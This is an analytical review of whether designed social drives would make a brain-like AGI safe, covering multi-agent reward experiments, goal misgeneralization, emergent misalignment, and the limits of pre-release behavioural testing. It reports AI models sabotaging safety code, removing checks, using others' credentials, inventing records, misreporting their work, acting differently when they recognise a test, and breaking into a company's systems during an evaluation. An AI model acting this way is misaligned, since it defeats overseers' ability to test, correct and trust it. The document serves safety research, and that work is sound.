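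The other protection is that people differ. Suppose an organisation relies on 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing to betray it. About ten will be willing, and the other 990 can probably contain the damage. The chance that more than 50 are willing is far below one in a billion. Now suppose the organisation relies on 1,000 copies of one agent, which has a 1% chance of being willing. The expected number of willing copies is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are willing and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are, which would leave nobody to contain the damage.

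Neither case is quite realistic. People who share a culture or a commander often fail together, as Milgram's volunteers did when most of them obeyed. Copies of an AGI would have different conversations, and with continual learning they would gradually become different agents. A fault they started with might disappear in some copies and remain in others.

Copies also have an advantage, because what testers learn about one applies at first to all of them. Developers who found the cause of a fault in one copy could correct it in every copy, whereas catching one embezzler does not make a bank's other cashiers more honest. Developers could also train several agents on different experience, so that a fault in one would be less likely to appear in the others, and have the agents watch each other. Those agents might still be as alike as identical twins, and testers would have to examine each one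 separately.

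## Experiments with artificial agents given social rewards or traits

Researchers can write a social motive into an artificial agent's reward function, train the agent several times, then change its circumstances and see whether it still behaves well, which would be impossible with people. But these agents are far simpler than an AGI would be. Most collect food on a small grid, and none can think about what others think of it, so the experiments test motives similar to Sympathy Reward, and researchers learn almost nothing from them about Approval Reward. Experiments on language models use much more capable systems, but those systems became human-like in a different way.

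### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. It has two parts, which the researchers loosely call guilt and envy:

*felt reward = own reward − guilt × (average lead over the others) − envy × (average gap behind the others)*

Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that the agents pick bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50.

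Selfish agents did badly in both games, Cleanup and Harvest. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup, because an agent that was ahead could reduce its guilt by growing apples for the others. In guilty groups, two of the five agents regularly cleaned. Envy did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could stop the whole group from overharvesting by fining the greedy ones, although the fines wasted a great deal of reward.

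Someone who had seen only Cleanup would have concluded that guilt matters and envy doesn't. Byrnes wants to leave hostile drives out of an AGI, but in Harvest a hostile drive, envy, was the main check on overharvesting. The comparison is loose, since an AGI could understand why overharvesting is bad and wouldn't need envy to stop it. But the results show that designers can't judge from one kind of situation which drives they can leave out.

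In a side experiment, the same envy led agents to press a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, even though they gained nothing by it. Guilty agents gave away their own apples in a similar game, but they were easy to exploit, and guilt sustained cooperation in Cleanup only when most of the group felt it. Delaying the guilt in Cleanup or the envy in Harvest removed the benefit.

### The same motives in other conditions

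Hughes and colleagues told their agents exactly how much reward the others received, which people can't see about each other. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built agents that learn from their own experience which events are rewarding, then use that knowledge to judge how others are doing. In Byrnes's account, you sense that your boss is tense in a similar way.

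Judging others by what they have just earned can mislead an agent. An agent that has been cleaning the river looks poor, even though apples will soon grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added a look-ahead, in which the agent estimates what it would earn from now on in the other's position. With this, a dislike of inequality worked very well in a five-agent version of Cleanup, where each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

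Two other motives had results that their descriptions wouldn't suggest. Pure benevolence rewards an agent when the others' average reward rises. Benevolent agents that knew the others' true rewards produced the most apples, 1,530, but two of the five did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. All five had the same motive, but it gave them no reason to share the work, because an average doesn't depend on who gets the apples. Agents with strong guilt and exact knowledge of everyone's rewards stopped eating, and the group harvested nothing.

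The researchers then limited each agent's view to a window of 15 by 15 squares and trained new agents. The dislike of inequality no longer sustained cooperation, although the agents judged each other's current rewards as accurately as before. It failed because the look-ahead estimated an agent's prospects from a window showing a different part of the map, so agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation. The same component had made the motive work in the first setting, so tests in that setting alone could not have revealed the problem.

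The agent design from 2018 prevented overharvesting in groups of five but performed very poorly in a similar game with seven agents. The agents fined each other or almost stopped harvesting, and the group's total reward averaged −1,935. The learning algorithm, the map and the strengths of the motives also differed, so group size may not be the cause.

One failure occurred even though the environment stayed the same. In Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 point of reward to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and gain 10 points each. The researchers gave some agents a motive that weighs their own reward against the others', and chose its strength using three training runs. A weak motive was enough in those runs, but in eight new runs at the same strength, the agents reached only about half of the best possible score. Chance differences in training caused the failure.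 Similar differences might lead two AGIs with the same reward function to develop different characters.

### Sharing a partner's distress

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, asked whether an agent must be affected by another's need before it will help, or whether knowing about the need is enough. They based their simplest experiment on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent has food, which it can eat or pass to a partner that can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent eats. The agent with the food earns reward by reducing a drive, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low.

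Agents that cared only about their own energy hardly ever shared. Letting them see the partner's energy made no difference. They shared once the researchers coupled the two drives:

*drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive*

Suppose the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing the food reduces the combined drive by 1.47 and brings a 10% chance of raising it by 2.94, an expected increase of about 0.29. Without the coupling, the agent gets the expected increase but not the reduction. It was therefore predictable before the experiment that seeing the partner's need wouldn't be enough to make the agent pass the food.

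The coupled agents had the same drive but learned different habits depending on whether they could see their partner's energy. Those that couldn't see it passed food constantly, even when the partner didn't need it, while those that could passed food mostly when the partner's energy was low.

In a follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man showed the agent only its partner's "expression" instead of telling it directly how the partner was doing. The expression was five numbers that depended on energy in the same way for both agents, and the agent learned to read its partner's by watching its own. In a task where the agent had to carry food along a row of squares, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps in the best version, compared with about 340 when the agent could read its partner but had no coupling. Coupled pairs also survived for more than 1,100 steps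 when the agent had never learned to read expressions, which the researchers can't yet explain.

This method works because both agents express their feelings the same way. An AGI without a human body couldn't learn what tears mean by noticing when it cries, so its designers would have to label human emotions for it, as Byrnes suggests.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested the same idea with an agent that follows hand-written rules. Because the agent doesn't learn, he could calculate exactly how strong the coupling had to be before it gave up its food. When the agent made a single choice between eating the food and passing it, the threshold was about 0.91. Helping left the agent with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. When the agent had to fetch food and carry it down a corridor, a coupling of 0.25 was enough.

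Sanyal then raised the energy needed to live and move, and changed how much energy food provided. The agent no longer helped at any coupling strength he tried, up to 1. An observer who saw it only under these conditions would think it was indifferent to its partner, though the coupling was still there. When he cut the coupling or fed it false information about the partner, the agent stopped helping even in easy conditions. He could tell the two failures apart because he could read and edit every rule the agent followed, which nobody can yet do with a large trained network.

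*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) derived the weight of a guilt reward from a published brain-imaging study of people who felt responsible for someone else's loss. A weight of this size brought the agents' choices in a matching lottery game closer to human choices. This is a promising way to choose a starting value, but Sanyal's thresholds suggest that a weight that suits one situation may be wrong for another.

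### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may learn to rely on each other's habits. Melting Pot, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, checks for this by placing trained agents with unfamiliar ones. The testers have trained these unfamiliar agents to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning a river only when others are cleaning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents being tested already know the game, so only the other agents are new to them.

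In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Joel Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with "prosocial" ones, which received the group's average reward instead of their own. In two games about coordination, prosocial versions of two kinds of agent did about as well as the selfish ones during training but worse when they played with strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, and uncooperative strangers took advantage of them. In Clean Up, a game much like the one Hughes and colleagues used, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that moved at random.

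These scores measure how well the trained agents do for themselves. An agent that gives too much to a cheat scores badly, even though its motives may be fine. On average, the strangers earned more when they played with prosocial agents, and their earnings are closer to what people care about in an AGI. An AGI that was easy to exploit would still be dangerous, since anyone who knew how to appeal to its sympathy could misuse it.

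In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 Melting Pot tests. They listed what each test required, such as forgiveness or reciprocity, and used the list to build a model that predicted how each entry would do. For most entries this worked better than guessing the entry's average score, but for several it worked poorly. This was an easy kind of prediction because the scores used to build the model and the scores used to check it came from the same 51 tests. The results therefore don't show that the model could predict behaviour in a new social situation.

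The analysis also found that the best entries did especially well on tests that needed no prosocial ability. The winner used rules that its makers had written by hand for particular games. A developer who chose an agent by its score in this contest might therefore have chosen one that was good at games but no more cooperative than the rest.

A later contest, Concordia, used language models in situations such as haggling, organising a strike and agreeing on a pub. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams wrote software around the same model, Gemma 2. The average score was about 0.43 out of 1, and only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Gemma 2 is now old and was small even then, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. But several participants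 reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, which can happen with any model if developers keep adjusting an agent until it passes the tests they can see.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if its reward function is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoiding monsters, to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the monsters skilfully, but it missed the coin and ran to the end.

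In training, an agent that wanted the coin would have earned the same reward as one that wanted to reach the end. The problem became rarer as the researchers put the coin in random places more often. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a little variety could be enough, since agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent keeps learning without further reward after the coin has moved, and pursues the coin.

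These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew to separate the coin from the end of the level. With a social agent, the designers would first have to identify which pairs to separate. "People are well" and "people tell me they are well" may coincide throughout training, as may "I was honest" and "Hugh was pleased with me". The designers might vary many details of the training without separating a pair that matters.

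### Training a model to treat others as itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried to make a language model less deceptive. They gave it pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, and adjusted the model so that its internal activity was more alike for the two. They reasoned that to deceive someone, a model must keep its own point of view separate from the other person's. They didn't reward honesty or show the model any honest answers.

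In the test, a burglar asks the model which room to go to, and the deceptive answer sends him away from the valuable object. Training cut the rate of deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in one model, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in two larger ones. Training all three models, with five runs each, took about 65 minutes.

The effect is large, but it isn't clear that the models became kinder or more honest. Many kind people would lie to a burglar. The training may also have left the models less able to tell whose wishes a question was about, so that they named the room they would have picked for themselves. A better test would include cases where an honest answer hurts the person asking and cases where a confused model and an honest one would answer differently.

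In Byrnes's theory, too, the brain uses the same machinery for its own feelings and other people's, but it needs a signal to tell them apart. Without that signal, an agent that noticed a hungry child might eat something itself. So more overlap between self and other isn't always better, and overlap alone doesn't make anyone else's welfare rewarding.

### Narrow training that changed conduct broadly

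In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

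The effect depended on the apparent reason for writing insecure code. In another version of the examples, users asked for the code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same insecure code, but its other answers stayed normal.

Before publishing, the team showed expert researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The list included the real results, which the researchers rated as highly surprising.

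Others have since found the effect in many models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produced it in three families of models, sometimes through a very small change to the network. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Meta's Llama 3.3 from zero to about 41%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty while it was answering. Its score on an honesty test rose above the original model's, but at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. Testers who found this model honest therefore couldn't have assumed that it meant well.

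Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven. They used a model's internal activity on a question before the training to partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This is useful for predicting how a known effect varies, but it would not have let Betley's team foresee the effect itself.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a similar change can begin with cheating. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it on real training tasks where those cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved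 when it worked as an agent. The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It went on cheating but mostly did not become worse in other ways.

I think this is the most important result here for the social-drive proposal. The reward and the cheating were the same with and without the permission. Only the meaning of the act differed, yet the resulting models behaved very differently. A designer who knew only the reward function could not have predicted which model would result. Something similar might happen in an agent with Approval Reward, which would develop a picture of the kind of agent it is. If its training happened to reward a few small lies, it might stop being proud of its honesty, or it might decide that those lies didn't count.

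Training can also give a model a chosen character, at least on the surface. Sharan Maiya and colleagues (2025) gave language models one of eleven characters by training them on written descriptions of it. When users tried to talk the models out of their characters, the trained characters held up better than those set by simple instructions. But the same method produced both a deeply caring character and a malevolent one, so its success is not evidence that models tend towards kindness. It also doesn't show whether a caring character would last if the model had a strong incentive to drop it.

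### Imitating people and having drives like theirs

*A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (2022) lists three ways to make a robot sociable. Engineers can script its behaviour in detail, reward it for tasks that require cooperation and hope it picks up social skills, or build in social rewards like those evolution gave people. Byrnes's proposal takes the third approach. Language models got most of their social behaviour in a fourth way, by imitating what people have written.

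In the main part of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in human text. It writes kindly to a widow because that is how people write to widows. This part of the training doesn't depend on whether any widow feels better. An agent with Sympathy Reward would find her relief rewarding and look for whatever brought it, which might be a kind letter, a drug, or a lie about how her husband died. The difference isn't absolute, because companies later train language models with rewards too, often for answers that people rate highly.

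Kindness in a language model isn't good evidence that social drives would produce kindness. The model could be kind because its training text contained so many kind people, whether or not drives in the hypothalamus make humans kind. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience might offer to AI safety, cites Byrnes's estimate that about 96% of the brain learns from scratch. Human writing comes from adults who have already done that learning, so a language model can copy the results without having the drives that guided it.

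For the same reason, bad behaviour in a language model isn't good evidence against social drives. Emergent misalignment plausibly happens because a model has learned many characters from its text, and training on secretly harmful code moves it towards the kind of character who would write such code. This would explain why the security class made such a difference. An agent that had never learned from human text might not have those characters to move between. But Byrnes leans towards showing his agent a lot of video of people, so it might learn many characters too and have the same weakness.

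Agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reward also tend to fail in different situations. An imitator tends to fail in unusual ones, such as running a thousand copies of itself, because it has few human examples to copy. A reward-driven agent might behave worse than an imitator even in ordinary situations if it found an easier way to earn its reward than people use. Testers who learned where to look for problems by studying language models could therefore look in the wrong situations when testing reward-driven agents.

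Findings that appear both in agents trained on reward and in models trained on text are more likely to carry over to a brain-like AGI. Training determined how the CoinRun agent and Betley's model behaved on their training tasks, but not how they behaved elsewhere, and I expect the same of a brain-like AGI. I am much less confident that it would become hostile after writing bad code, or that strong guilt would make it stop eating apples.

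### Results that would count for or against the proposal

A real test of the proposal would need agents with Approval Reward, which none of the agents described here had. Researchers could train one group of agents with both social rewards and another to get high ratings from the people they dealt with. Both groups would probably be honest while people could check what they said. The researchers would then let the agents learn that nobody could check any more. If pride in honesty lasts when nobody can check, as Byrnes's optimist expects, the first group should keep telling the truth longer than the second. If his pessimist is right, both groups should start to lie whenever lying benefits them.

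The researchers would need to write down their predictions before the experiment, because Byrnes's theory can explain many results afterwards. Suppose his optimist gives an 80% probability that the first group stays honest, and his pessimist gives 20%. Continued honesty would then favour the optimist's view by a factor of four, and the group starting to lie would favour the pessimist's by the same factor. The most worrying result would be if more intelligent agents lied sooner.

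Researchers could also test Byrnes's idea about eye contact by building two groups of agents, one whose circuit fires mainly when someone looks at them and another whose circuit also fires in response to people who haven't noticed them. If he is right, the second group should be more willing to help people who will never find out who helped. If the two groups behaved the same, that part of the theory would probably be wrong, though the agents might be too limited to develop either motive.

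Sanyal's agent shows that failing to help can have causes other than a lack of concern, so researchers would have to check that the agents were able to help. They should also be wary of success if they adjusted the strengths of the drives for each new setting. Mohamed and colleagues did this for each game, which is reasonable for finding out what a motive can do, but someone who releases an AGI has to choose the strengths before knowing what it will face. In a fair test, researchers would therefore fix the strengths in one environment, train many agents, and move those agents to another environment that the designers had never seen.

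## Behavioural tests before release

Suppose every agent behaves well in every trial of that test. Even under ideal conditions, this result is consistent with a higher rate of misbehaviour after release than most people expect.

### What a clean record shows

An agent that fails at a rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability

*(1 − p)^n*

Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Unless *n* is small, the answer is close to

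*3 / n*

If an agent completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, it would fail about 300,000 times in a billion decisions. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of testing for very rare failures decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but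 budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

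They also calculated what someone with no other information should expect after a period of perfect running. If a system has run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one, but only a one in ten chance of another 9,000. People who know more about the system can be more confident. But to expect a million hours without a failure after testing for a thousand, they must have more or less expected a million before the test, mainly because of other evidence, such as a well-tested theory of the design.

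A developer's past successes help a little in predicting how its next agent will behave. If a training method has produced eight well-behaved agents out of eight, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 9/10 chance that the ninth will behave well. This assumes that the ninth agent resembles the others, which is doubtful if it is also much more intelligent.

Trials of an AI cost far less than trials of a flight computer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that language models already answer billions of queries a day. A company could therefore perhaps afford three billion short test conversations, but it would still have to judge whether each answer was acceptable. It may take years to learn whether a piece of advice was manipulative, and if graders catch only half of the failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles. A realistic trial of an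 AGI might also require it to run a company for a year, and such a trial could not be repeated three billion times.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and make 100 small variations of each. If *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two variations on the same scenario, their 10,000 trials are worth roughly

*10,000 / (1 + 99r)*

independent ones. If all the variations on a scenario turn out alike, *r* is 1, and the testers really have 100 trials and a bound of 3%. If *r* is 0.1, they have about 917 trials and a bound of 0.33%. A clean record contains no failures from which to estimate *r*, so they would have to guess it.

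### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues try to get more information from each trial. A language model's answers are partly random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They estimate that chance for every question in a test, then use the riskiest questions to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest question in a typical batch of 100 has a one in a million chance (10^−6) of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a batch of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion each time the batch grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 questions should then have a chance of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. If *p* is the riskiest question's chance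 of getting a harmful answer, log(−log *p*) falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of questions rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest questions in the test, using extreme value theory, which predicts this pattern under fairly general conditions.

They tried it on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method underestimated it 72% of the time.

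Another experiment came closer to testing motives. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, each giving a model a role such as medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions where one option was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. From a small sample of the instructions, they forecast the highest probability of the model choosing the bad option. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where none of the instructions in the sample had made the model favour that option. They warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

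These results are impressive for a hard problem, but they depend on users asking the same kinds of questions as those in the test. The researchers didn't study what happens when the kinds of questions change. Their largest forecasts also covered only about a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, while going from 10,000 trials to a billion decisions is a hundred-thousandfold increase.

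The method also works only if faint signs of the danger appear before it becomes serious. The invented agent that respected a patient's refusal would impose any drug worth more than 16 units of pleasure. If it always chose the act with the higher score, its chance of imposing a weaker drug would be zero, and testers would have no trend to extrapolate. If its choices were slightly random, tests close to 16 units would give some warning. Littlewood and Strigini think software usually fails abruptly, when a particular combination of events occurs, whereas a bridge fails when a load that engineers can measure becomes too great.

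### Searching for failures

Testers can also actively search for bad behaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for faults in its models. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, and invented records without telling the user.

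A search like this finds faults that random trials would take years to reach. But testers can't apply the 3/*n* rule to its results, because they didn't choose the trials at random. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that the auditors' findings depend on their access and resources, and don't show how common a fault is in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that a search may turn up failures too rare to matter and miss serious ones if testers look in the wrong place.

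Even an incomplete theory of the agent's drives would help auditors choose what to test. For example, they could try to lead a social agent into each of the five ways of turning off sympathy that Byrnes lists. To estimate how often the auditors miss faults, developers could first test them on agents with planted faults. If the auditors found 80% of those, and real faults were no harder to find, they would be five times as likely to find nothing in a sound agent as in a faulty one.

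### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in use, which evaluation awareness can undermine. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation of its models is better at recognising tests. The more capable ones notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, made-up data and obstacles that look planted, so a test that was realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next. Even a replay of a real conversation can contain such clues.

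Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI measured how often models mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. They compared six models on a test of whether models heed warnings and on similar real work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and, wrongly, in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

Anthropic publishes a different measure in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator examines the model's internal activity as well as its words, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for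 Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, which count only what a model writes down and include cases where awareness of being tested made no difference.

Evaluation awareness is also increasing in other models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

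A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 didn't always say so when it recognised a test. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a marker in its output when it recognises a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. Other researchers can then check their detection methods on a model that is known to recognise tests without saying so.

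### How awareness changes behaviour

High rates of awareness would do little harm if models behaved the same way whether or not they thought they were being tested. cheema complains that Anthropic's latest card gives neither the direction nor the size of awareness's effect on behaviour. Anthropic judged the effect to be modest for an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from the people they work for. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The two organisations also altered the models' reasoning and found that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less common (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). The models may therefore have improved partly because they recognised the tests, and not only because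 their motives were better.

Later studies reached different results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that reasoning about being tested had little effect on how several openly available models answered benchmark questions. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In another experiment, models trained on documents about the design of evaluations scored as safer without mentioning a test.

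In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice also first thought Fable 5.2 was almost unbelievably honest on other tasks, but a closer look showed that it had misdescribed some of its solutions. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop in Fable 5.2's rate is too large to be explained by chance alone.

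Hsu and Arnesen, by contrast, found that all six of their models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about heeding warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so some of the gap may have other causes.

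Testers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that models always look better in tests than they are. They could discard the trials in which a model seemed to recognise the test. If that removed 43% of 10,000 clean trials, the remaining 5,700 would still give a fairly tight bound of about 0.05%. But the remaining trials would probably be the most ordinary ones, because a model is more likely to become suspicious in unusual situations, such as being offered control of a bank. Testers would lose the trials they most needed.

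Some of this might not carry over to a brain-like AGI. Language models have read a great deal about how people test AI, and an AGI that had learned mostly from video might know much less about it. But it could still notice that a simulated world is inconsistent, because that takes only general intelligence, and an AGI would have more of that than any model in these studies.

### Situations that nobody can stage

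Trials that resemble ordinary use may never include the rare situations in which an agent could do serious harm. Suppose an agent gets a real chance to seize power in one decision out of a million, and takes that chance one time in ten. In 10,000 trials that match ordinary use perfectly, there is a 99% chance that no such opportunity comes up and the agent passes. In a billion decisions after release, it would get about 1,000 opportunities and take about 100 of them, any one of which might be enough for it to seize power.

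Testers can create the opportunities themselves. If they staged 300 and the agent took none, they could put an upper bound of 1% on how often it takes one, which is much more useful than the 10,000 ordinary trials. This works only if the agent believes the situation is real. Testers can't safely use a real power grid, for example, so they have to simulate one, with phone calls from engineers, weather that matches the demand for electricity, and news reports the next morning. The more intelligent the agent, the more of these details they must get right.

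Other situations can't be tested because they don't exist yet. Nobody can test how an agent would use a drug that chemists haven't invented, or how it would treat people after everyone had come to depend on it over fifty years. Testers can describe such a future and ask the agent what it would do, but its answer may not match its later behaviour. The seminary students in Darley and Batson's experiment would presumably have said that they would stop for a sick man, yet many of them didn't.

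A test with simulated stakes can still have real consequences. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations that summer. By September, the recent disclosures had made Anthropic less certain about the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe, so it had raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low".

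### An agent that has changed since the test

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be than the old one. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired system for a long time and see whether it fails. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each time of interest. Continual learning is similar to repeated repair because it keeps changing the system, but nobody chooses or checks the changes.

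Developers could stop the agent from learning after release, which would keep earlier test results valid but give up much of what makes a brain-like AGI useful. They could also test how agents like it tend to develop. If the agent ran as fast as Byrnes thinks possible, they could put 300 copies through different simulated lives within weeks and test each copy at the end. If all the copies still behaved well, probably no more than about 1% of such lives would spoil an agent's character.

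Each simulated life counts as one trial, however many good decisions the agent makes in it, because a change of character would affect all its later decisions at once. A bound of 1% is also much weaker than aircraft engineers want. And the simulated lives would have to resemble the real one in whatever ways shape motives, but Byrnes's theory can't yet specify what those are.

### Sandbox tests and the wish for approval

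A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's actions should not affect the outside world. Testers could fill one with simulated people and watch how an agent with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward treats them. Nobody has built such an agent, so researchers can only judge the value of this test by reasoning from the design.

Behavioural testing should be good at revealing faults that the agent has no reason to hide. An agent whose moral circle leaves out people with an unfamiliar accent would probably neglect them in the sandbox, at least until it learned that its testers disapproved. An agent that can't read faces would comfort the wrong people. One with far too much sympathy might start handing out drugs, and one with too little would walk past people in trouble. Developers could find and correct many such faults before release.

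A bad result could still be a false alarm. An agent that realised the people in the test were simulated might mistreat them, as human players mistreat video game characters, while caring a great deal about real people.

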